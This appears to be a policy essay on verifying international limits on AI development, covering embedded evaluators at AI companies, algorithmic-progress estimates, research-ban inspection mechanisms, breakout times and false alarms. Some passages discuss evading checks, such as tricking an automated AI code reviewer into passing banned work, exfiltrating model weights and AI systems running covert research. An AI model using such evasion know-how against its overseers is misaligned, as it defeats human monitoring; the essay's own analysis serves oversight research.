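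In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but said the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

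In a more limited exercise, Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The announced tasks concern alignment, monitoring and biological risk. None involves confirming that a company kept its training below a numerical limit, and METR's terms at Anthropic would make that difficult. The simplest way to calculate the size of a training run starts with the model's number of parameters, which is normally part of its architecture. Treaty inspectors would have to insist on seeing that number.

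### Why a chosen evaluator is weaker evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and agree the scope with them. Anthropic also pays Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it accepts access and free use of models.

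An unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* gives a rare direct example. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

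Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This goes somewhat too far. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, at a time when Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

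But readers outside the company can't check that report properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions would leave Beijing with an American non-profit's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

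Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference for a treaty is that banks, unlike AI companies, do not choose who examines them. A rival state would choose its own inspectors, would not need the company's goodwill, and could check what they saw against its own intelligence. If Chinese inspectors reported that an American company had complied, their report would be persuasive because China would gain from exposing a breach. Their accusations would deserve more caution for the same reason. By contrast, an evaluator chosen by the company is more convincing when it criticizes the company than when it approves.

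### Trade secrets and staged records

Foreign inspectors with access to a company's code would learn how it builds its models. AI Frontiers argues that they would learn little their government could not already find out. Employees move between companies and post breakthroughs on Slack, and spies can bribe staff or break into computers. Any country that raced ahead would probably lose its methods to its rival anyway.

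AI companies act as if they still have valuable secrets to protect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. According to Reuters, the measures discussed during the negotiations included having company employees watch the evaluators work. A government can order a company to give inspectors more access, but it would be giving a foreign state a complete and current record, whereas theft tends to yield only parts of one. Keeping phones and drives out of inspection rooms would slow the copying of code, but inspectors could still remember the ideas they saw.

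The trade-secret objection applies mainly to caps. Under a cap, inspectors need to understand the newest training methods to judge whether a permitted run matches the developer's description, and their government could use those methods to get more capability from its own permitted computing. Inspectors checking a halt would see far fewer secrets, unless the halt also restricts research.

A company could also give inspectors false records or leave some records out. Inspectors can discover that records are missing without proving that the company meant to deceive them, as happened in the OpenAI investigation. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at the company but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have had to work from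 the less complete set.

AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors guard against staging by drawing on many different sources. To hide a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips, a company would have to fake 26 days of job logs and telemetry, fabricate matching messages, and get hundreds of employees to tell the same story. That seems very hard to sustain while inspectors work in the same building. A small post-training run would be much easier to disguise, because a few engineers could do it under the name of an approved project. If a state helped with the deception, the network taps that the AI Futures Project wants would give inspectors at least one record that the company did not write.

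### Hidden teams and withdrawn access

Even perfect inspections of known companies would reveal little about a team working somewhere else. The AI Frontiers essay proposes looking for such teams through the usual search for undeclared chips, which it calls straightforward, but the smuggling estimates suggest otherwise. Government laboratories would be especially hard to inspect, since a state might refuse entry to a secret military site whether or not it was training a forbidden model there.

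Inspectors inside companies could still help with the search. A serious covert project needs experienced researchers, and an inspector with access to staff records might notice if thirty of them left for vaguely described jobs in the same spring. The inspector might also find logs of somebody copying model weights or training code to an outside address. A state could avoid leaving either clue by recruiting people who had never worked at an inspected company, but its project would probably progress more slowly.

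Finally, a state can expel the inspectors. AI Frontiers argues that the other side could then slow AI development by force or pressure, through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks that corrupt training data. Such threats might persuade a state to let the inspectors stay, but they would not replace the information lost if it expelled them. Under a full shutdown, satellites and power readings could still show a large closed site restarting after an expulsion. Under a cap or a training halt, the declared data centres would be just as busy after the inspectors left, and outsiders would have to guess what the chips were doing.

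## Checking limits on AI research

A limit on training FLOP gets weaker every year, even if everybody obeys it, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. A developer who stays just under the limit can keep building stronger models. Scher and colleagues expect these improvements to begin before their agreement takes effect, and they think a halt might have to last for decades, so their draft restricts research as well as chips. But research is much harder to detect than a training run, and inspectors wouldn't have to monitor it if the agreement only capped training size.

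### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

Analysts measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a figure of about threefold a year for language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then assumed that

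capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the three families of Meta models gave quite different values of k, so the estimate of this factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

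MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. For each level, the author fitted a line to the decline in compute. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. These figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. That may be the more useful measure for a halt, since a violator trying to match today's frontier models would be catching up.

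Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. It also warns that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

The table applies these rates to MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Run today that a 10^24 FLOP run would match in two years | Time until it matches today's 9 × 10^25 FLOP run |
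|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | RAND | 9 × 10^24 | 4.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, a lawful run two years from now would produce a model that would take 36 times the legal limit to train today. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP would also weaken. After about two years and seven months, a run of that size would match a 10^24 FLOP run today, and its developer wouldn't have to report it.

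The parties could lower the thresholds every year to compensate, but searching for hidden chips would soon become hopeless. A violator now needs about 79 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the limit fell sixfold each year, about two H100s would be enough after two years. Looser caps also become outdated, probably faster, because research continues under them. But the parties could keep lowering a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for longer, since a violator would still need about 1,100 H100s after two years of the same cuts.

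### Why a halt would also slow the algorithms

All of these estimates come from years when companies spent heavily on research and kept training larger models. A halt would change both. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if an agreement made it illegal, because investors would leave and many researchers would obey the law or avoid the stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the agreement would be enforced.

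Suppose research effort falls to a tenth of its usual level. If progress slows by the same proportion, ten years of a halt bring one ordinary year of progress, a sixfold gain in efficiency. A training run at MIRI's limit would then match a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP today, about the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. But progress might slow only to a third of its usual rate, for instance if the most determined researchers carry on and large teams had been duplicating each other's work. Efficiency would then rise almost 400-fold in ten years, and a run at the limit would match one of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

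Smaller training runs would also hold researchers back, because some improvements work well only at large scale. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A large part of measured progress may therefore come from using a few such inventions in larger runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that some compute-dependent improvements brought little benefit in tests or made models worse. Researchers who could train only small models might discard such ideas, or never learn which ones were good.

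This evidence is suggestive but thin. The transformer experiments were tiny, and the claim about modern models relies on extrapolating from them by about five orders of magnitude. Much progress also comes from better data, such as filtered text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which people can improve without larger runs. Epoch AI noted that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. A training halt without research restrictions would probably slow algorithmic progress a good deal but not stop it. The parties could perhaps accept the remaining progress during a one-year halt, but probably not during a ten-year one.

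### What makes research visible

Most ideas in machine learning have to be tested on chips, but some need only a few. Scher cites a study by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For around half of these innovations, developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days, and MIRI's draft leaves groups of 16 unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

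Other research is easier to notice. Engineers report that many ideas succeed in small tests and fail in bigger ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier eventually needs a larger cluster. Few people can do this work. Estimates of the number of relevant researchers range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. These researchers also tend to write down their ideas and results, which leaves records for investigators to examine.

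AI systems that do the research themselves would remove much of this evidence. A secret project today needs chips and experts, who might report it, but later it might need only chips and a capable model. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections, but only if the systems ran on chips that inspectors had already found.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

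Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups. He leaves open exactly which research an agreement would ban, so the problem of defining dangerous research remains. Within each group, the table follows his order of priority, which is based on likely effectiveness and drawbacks such as lost privacy.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
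| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on staff computers; checks on the use of chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; records on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; screening of requests and answers; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; chips that run only approved models |
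| Spread of knowledge and models (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Five of these (the leaders' orders, the education of researchers and all of the last group) don't verify anything in the usual sense. Scher includes them because they would still give other governments some reason for confidence.

**Whistleblowers.** Inspectors would set up secure reporting channels, including anonymous ones, and offer rewards. Scher bases this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would probably need its own reward fund, since a state that hides a project is unlikely to pay a fine for it.

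**Interviews.** Inspectors would ask high-risk researchers what they have worked on since the ban began, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country watching for misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Researchers can lie, and polygraphs don't screen them reliably. Suppose 50 out of 20,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test flags 90 per cent of liars but also 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 45 violators and 1,995 innocent researchers. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but in this example about 98 per cent of those investigated would be innocent.

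**Intelligence.** Agencies could watch known experts and organisations by intercepting communications, recruiting sources, and looking for payments for rented chips or new staff. Unknown projects are harder to find because AI research needs only a modest number of chips, while secret weapons programmes often need distinctive materials and factories. Some violators might reveal themselves by publishing, especially if they oppose the ban on principle. AI inspectors could check scientific literature for clues, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does for nuclear programmes.

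International inspectors with warrants would search offices, homes, files and computers for research notes and results. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own researchers or for a foreign government to search whomever it liked. Short notice would reduce the risk that a local official warns the suspect.

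In automated code review, an AI system would check research code, experiment logs and documents at declared organisations and flag anything that looked like banned work. It could report that a file contained a new training algorithm without showing the file to foreign inspectors, which would protect trade secrets better than letting them read company logs. But inspectors would have to confirm that the system checked all the code and that nobody could trick it into passing banned work.

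Reviewers could also compare the code for every training run on declared clusters with methods known before the ban. A covert team might develop an algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want far more computing power to use it, but it couldn't run the algorithm on declared clusters without exposing it. The team could still use hidden clusters, though under most plausible agreements the largest data centres would be monitored. This may be the best of the technical ideas, because inspectors don't have to catch the team making the discovery.

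Requiring scientists in neighbouring fields to register their research plans for approval before starting work would help with the definition problem. Anyone who did banned work would have either received approval by mistake or avoided registration. Inspectors could prove that someone had avoided registration much more easily than they could prove that a piece of mathematics would advance AI. Reviewers would still have to predict where a project might lead, which is difficult for any research.

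### Which mechanisms are not ready

Scher thinks governments could introduce whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements fairly quickly. The checks on chip use need the most development. For example, researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but inspectors can't use them yet. Software that limits chips to approved models would resemble the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Inspectors could also test a company's models for gains the company couldn't explain. But nobody can reliably predict how much a change in training should improve a model, so a surprising score would only be a reason to look further.

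Scher warns that some mechanisms might be undesirable. Governments could use them to persecute opponents, suppress legitimate science or spy on companies. He considers whistleblowing one of the least intrusive measures, but he doesn't say which measures he would reject. Monitoring software on researchers' computers, workplaces that ban personal devices, and sting operations seem the easiest to abuse. Without these three, governments would still have most of the methods Scher considers especially useful, namely whistleblowers, intelligence, and automated reviews of code, training and AI use.

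None of these measures removes his main worry, a hidden data centre where people or AI systems can test ideas. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that better algorithms or distributed training could make verification much harder. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would undermine inspection.

### Publishing the research instead

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, takes almost the opposite approach, letting research continue under rules meant to slow it and make it safer, and making nearly all of it public. The scenario's *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes guarded research campuses that house several companies' data centres. American and Chinese monitors make sure each company logs its work. The public can see almost all the code, documents and experiments, while model weights and some of the data stay inside the campuses.

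To protect the weights, the campus limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. Sending out a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 23 days, even using the whole connection. Everything that leaves also goes into a free public database, so a thief would have to hide the weights in files that anyone could examine.

Publication could make cheating harder in two ways. A company that hid a forbidden run in its logs would have to deceive every outside researcher who might examine them, not just a few busy auditors. And a company would gain less from racing to find a better algorithm if its competitors could copy it at once.

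The second effect is probably modest. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, a commenter described a podcast exchange about researchers being more eager to make discoveries when they can publish them. A member of the project found the point compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

Openness also helps covert projects. The plan compares three degrees of openness. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but can go home, and outsiders read reports that both governments have approved. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send anything out. The table gives the authors' guesses for the share of algorithmic progress that would leak to covert projects. The authors call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts.

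The last column is an illustration that assumes algorithms improve sixfold a year for two years, or 36-fold in total, and that a leak of 67 per cent gives a covert project a gain of 36^0.67, or about 11-fold.

| Degree of openness | Share of progress leaked | Gain for a covert project after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | about 67 per cent | 11-fold |
| Filtered transparency | about 47 per cent | 5.4-fold |
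| Algorithmic security | about 14 per cent | 1.7-fold |

With full publication, a covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then do what takes 1.1 million today. Plan A would slow the search for new algorithms, so the real gain should be smaller. Plan A relies on this slowdown because, it argues, keeping algorithms secret is extremely difficult. It also describes bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects, and predicts that outside experts would catch mistakes that officials and companies would miss.

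Some readers reject that trade. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. If somebody published it, controls on giant data centres would no longer help. Another objects that people could apply new techniques to models whose weights are already public. A third disputes the first point, claiming without giving a source that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that's right, publication is much less dangerous as long as inspectors control the large clusters.

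The first commenter would limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, make spreading it a serious crime, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that if both governments learned of a dangerously efficient algorithm, either could secretly run it on hidden chips. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups, but the two states would still have to trust each other.

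Slowing research that remains lawful may also be difficult in practice. One critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset, with approval from a lenient regulator. Academics suspect that the dataset has made the company's model smarter, but standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The critic thinks such regulation could slow progress by no more than half, and is more confident that governments can control chips and factories. The imagined case fits the difficulty of measuring progress even from inside a company. Inspectors can learn what researchers did from published papers, but they still have to decide whether it exceeded the limit.

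### Who bears the burden

A research ban makes it illegal to produce some knowledge, while Plan A mostly removes the right to keep that knowledge private. The table compares what each design would require.

| Design | Researchers | Speech | Small laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | Banned work becomes a crime; people in nearby fields may face interviews and monitoring | Inspectors may review papers before publication | The topic rules apply however few chips a laboratory has |
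| Total research transparency | May continue, but the public can see their work on the research clusters | Few secrets and little censorship | Can buy the same access as large companies, but must share their discoveries |
| Filtered transparency | Work inside a guarded site and can go home | Governments redact reports | Outsiders see only what the reports contain |
| Algorithmic security | Live on site, cut off from the outside | Researchers can't tell outsiders about their work | Outsiders learn almost nothing about new methods |

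A research ban would burden small laboratories most. MIRI's training rules exempt small runs, but a ban on research topics has no such lower limit. A university group with four chips might have to register plans, keep records and submit papers without a compliance department to help. Governments could exempt small groups, but such a group could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

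Ordinary users would notice some of the checks too. Scher suggests using software to screen all user prompts and model answers, to stop people from using existing models for banned research. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, operators keep records of high-risk uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. They don't have to record most everyday uses, though users get full privacy only with models behind the frontier.

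Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told the AI Futures Project commenter that restrictions on what researchers may discuss would have some benefits. But he thought they would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, and would also cause the usual harms of restricting speech. He was open to the restrictions if governments had the will and could find a way to reduce those harms.

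Heavy restrictions could also make inspection harder. Whistleblowing and interviews work best when researchers think the rules are fair. People who face constant monitoring for lawful work, or prison for sharing an idea, may be less willing to report a colleague.

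## Acting on a suspected violation in time

Evidence of a violation helps only if the other parties can still act on it. If a state can train a forbidden model in six weeks, and its rivals take eight to find the run, confirm what it is and respond, their inspectors will have written an accurate report about a model that already exists. Breakout time is the period from the start of a violation to the point where it yields a dangerous or decisive capability. Inspection can prevent harm only if

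time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium would take days or weeks, so inspectors aim to notice within a month if a "significant quantity" is missing. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For spent reactor fuel the deadline is usually three months, and for low-enriched uranium it is a year.

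The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran first chose a breakout time of at least a year, up from two or three months. They then set cuts to Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks that were large enough, by their estimate, to meet that target. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its enrichment, American estimates of the breakout time fell to a few weeks or less.

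A state that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has already done about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A limit of 20 per cent therefore gives much less warning than a limit of 4 per cent, although nobody can make a practical bomb from uranium at either level.

### Why a higher ceiling on AI leaves less warning

A proposal published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 would base an AI pause on the Iranian approach. Its author asks how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning AI that can build its own successors without human help or make a biological attack possible. The parties would set the ceiling low enough to leave the warning time they wanted.

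A higher ceiling shortens the warning because less progress remains before a model becomes dangerous, and because the permitted models are better at helping researchers make that progress. Suppose getting from a harmless model to a dangerous one takes five equal steps, and the first takes 12 months. The table compares steady progress with progress in which each step takes two thirds as long as the one before.

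| Permitted level | Warning if every step takes 12 months | Warning if each step is a third shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of the way | 48 months | 19 months |
| 40 per cent | 36 months | 11 months |
| 60 per cent | 24 months | 6 months |
| 80 per cent | 12 months | 2.4 months |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the cap depends on the acceleration. Parties that want a year's warning could permit models 80 per cent of the way to danger in the first case, but less than 40 per cent in the second.

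The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years because AI progress is hard to predict: an estimate of three years might turn out to be one, and an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. The author guesses that developers are only one or two years from AI that can improve itself without help, so the parties would have to go back by destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. They could only go back to the level of models whose weights anyone can download, which are six to eight months behind the best private ones. That would give roughly 18 to 32 months of warning at the current pace.

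A violator with few chips would progress more slowly than that, so the parties could also gain time by restricting chips. In the author's example, permitting GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as permitting a weaker model and twice as many chips. Restricting chips is easier to verify than restricting models, because inspectors can count chips but cannot prove that a company has destroyed every copy of a model's weights.

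A breakout target is also hard to use as a rule. Two teams of assessors could easily disagree about whether a model is one year or three years from danger, just as they could about a risk ceiling. The target seems more useful for choosing limits on FLOP and chips, which inspectors can check.

### How quickly each restraint can be reversed

A state that broke the agreement to carry out the 9 × 10^25 FLOP run would need 26 days on 100,000 H100s. How soon it could finish would depend on the condition its chips were in under the agreement.

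| Starting point | Time before the run can start | Time until it finishes | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped training under way | None | 26 days | Chips, staff and software are already doing this kind of work |
| Existing models in use | Hours with the original network; ten days to three weeks after a refit for inference | 4 to 7 weeks | 1,000 racks, with 100 technicians who each restore up to one rack a day |
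| Chips idle but intact | One to four weeks; about four months if crews must reinstall everything | 5 to 8 weeks, or 5 months | A guess at the repairs needed; xAI's claim that it built a cluster of this size in 122 days |
| Supply chain dismantled | Perhaps a decade or more | Perhaps a decade or more | A judgement about how long it would take to rebuild the chip industry |

The first three rows are rough, untested engineering estimates, but they are close enough together to show that a halt that leaves the chips intact is quick to reverse. Switching the chips off adds a few weeks to the breakout time, and destroying both the chips and the factories might add years.

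A state that breaks a cap doesn't have to restart anything, but it may not gain much at first. If a lawful run has just reached a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, each extra day on 100,000 chips adds less than 1 per cent to the total, and doubling it takes another 145 days. The other parties therefore have a reasonable time to react if the dangerous level is well above the cap, but they may have only days if it is slightly above.

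A training halt has a similar weakness, because small amounts of post-training take little time. The same 100,000 chips could reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes. If that much post-training could make an existing model dangerous, no inspection would be fast enough, and the parties would need to have already restricted the model itself. Inference-only chips would help, since a state could not convert them for training.

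Violations would be quicker to detect under a full shutdown with intact chips, an advantage that the table doesn't show. Broken seals and a rising power reading would alert inspectors within hours, so the other parties could use nearly all of the five to eight weeks to respond. Under a cap, inspectors might take most of the 26 days to notice that a busy site was doing prohibited work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement leaves a risk of breakout because it lets owners keep their chips. They accept that a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry might take it a decade or more. They let owners keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, but that is hard to check.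 Verification could give other governments a few weeks' notice, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

The estimate of a decade depends on what the parties dismantle. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on a single German supplier for the optics. A state that had to reproduce both the machines and their optics would need many years.

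But SMIC already makes AI chips in China with older machines. If the parties destroyed the chips and left its factories standing, SMIC could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 6,700 wafers, or 11 per cent of a month's advanced capacity. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a factory, and installing the chips might take another four, so the state could start training after about seven months if it had enough memory chips. To make the delay close to a decade, the parties would have to dismantle the older production lines too.

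New kinds of hardware could also shorten the decade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that analog chips, which compute with physical processes instead of digital logic, could be millions of times more efficient and will start to spread between 2030 and 2035. This is a confident forecast about an immature technology, but an agreement meant to last decades would still need a way to add new kinds of chips to its list.

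### From alarm to sanction

The other half of the comparison is how quickly the parties can respond. Suppose power readings suggest that a building holds an undeclared cluster. A fairly brisk procedure might go like this:

1. **Alarm.** Analysts report the reading to the other parties, and the clock starts.
2. **Clarification.** The host has seven days to explain, for instance by showing that the building is a Bitcoin mine.
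3. **Challenge inspection.** The parties take three days to approve a visit and the host one more to open the building. Inspectors spend five days inside.
4. **Finding.** Experts from both sides examine the evidence and decide within 14 days whether it shows a violation.
5. **Sanction.** Governments demand that the host stop, and punish it if it refuses.

The finding comes 30 days after the alarm, four days after a 26-day run could have finished. Some real procedures are much slower. Under the Iran nuclear deal, a dispute over access to an undeclared site could alone last 24 days before inspectors entered.

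Many agreements have no such procedure. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements operate with no oversight. Under somewhat stronger agreements, parties can raise concerns but cannot oblige anyone to settle them. States may also hesitate to use the powers they have, as they have hesitated to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

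Economic sanctions are slower still, usually taking months or years to have an effect. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then let countries escalate to disrupting the violator's AI development by other means. Their draft first commits the parties to a dispute process, to avoid such action when it is unnecessary. But a government that expects a rival to succeed within weeks has a strong reason to bypass these steps and use sabotage or force.

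An interim freeze would reduce that pressure. The host would have to stop work at the suspected site during the clarification and let inspectors confirm the stoppage. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 H100s would cost about $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over the 30 days. A capped developer would resist this, particularly if rivals could trigger a freeze with weak evidence. Under a full halt, an innocent owner would lose nothing, because the site would already be off.

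### False alarms

Any procedure also has to cope with alarms that turn out to be mistakes. Suppose inspectors check 200 declared sites every month, and each check wrongly indicates a violation 0.5 per cent of the time. They make 2,400 checks a year, so they should expect

200 × 12 × 0.005 = 12 false alarms a year.

If there is also one real violation a year and the checks catch it 90 per cent of the time, only about 7 per cent of alarms are real. Officials who have dismissed a dozen false alarms may be slow to believe the next one, and an accused state can point to the earlier mistakes.

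Checking more often would find violations sooner but would also produce more false alarms. At the same error rate, weekly checks would produce 52 a year and daily checks 365. A second test helps much more. If every alarm triggers another check that is also wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, and for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong about once in 17 years. In practice the errors may well be related, because a faulty register or an unusual new chip could cause both tests to fail.

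The time it takes to clear an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. At a site under a full shutdown, inspectors can check at the rack whether the chips are on, perhaps within a day. The 12 false alarms would then take up 12 days a year. At a capped site, inspectors might have to reconcile weeks of chip-hours with the declared work. If that took 30 days each time, the same 12 alarms would leave the parties with about one unresolved accusation at any moment. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in the end a person has to decide whether a discrepancy in the computing records is an accounting error or a covert project.

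Ambiguous rules lengthen these disputes, because the parties have to settle what the rule means as well as what happened. Suppose a company's chips did 10 per cent more work than its declaration accounts for. Under a full shutdown, the only question is whether the chips ran. Under a training threshold, the company might reply that its engineers had improved efficiency, or that the extra work was inference and doesn't count. Under a risk ceiling, it could admit the extra work and argue that the resulting model was safe. Each reply might be honest and would take time to examine, while the company keeps training.

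The dispute over Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty lasted five years, but missiles changed little in that time. A six-month dispute over compliance with AI limits would be longer than every breakout time in the first three rows of the table.

Negotiators could shorten such disputes by deciding in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. They could, for example, treat any unexplained work above a certain size as a violation unless the owner proves otherwise within a week. This would speed up findings under a cap but also punish companies that kept poor records. A clear ban would need this rule less, though the accused state could still claim that the inspectors' instruments were faulty.

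### How the AI Futures Project rates its own plan

A party can also leave an agreement openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and both kinds have happened before. According to Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026), the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the past 20 years.

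The AI Futures Project has published estimates of the risks to Plan A, its slowdown scenario. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, cites a co-author's estimate that such a slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. The post's author estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones or gets close enough to force them to act. A comment on behalf of the group in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* puts the chance of a narrower event, a covert project matching top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it, at about 10 per cent.

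All of these are the judgements of people who designed the plan and want something like it to happen. They had no record of AI treaties to draw on, and Friedman's version of the first figure, 48 per cent, is more precise than anyone could justify. But the plan's designers have little reason to exaggerate the chance that it fails.

If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a 50 per cent risk over ten years would mean about 6.7 per cent a year. An agreement would then have an 81 per cent chance of lasting three years and a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting 30. The 30-year figure is relevant to MIRI's halt, which might have to continue for decades, although that halt could be more or less stable than Plan A.

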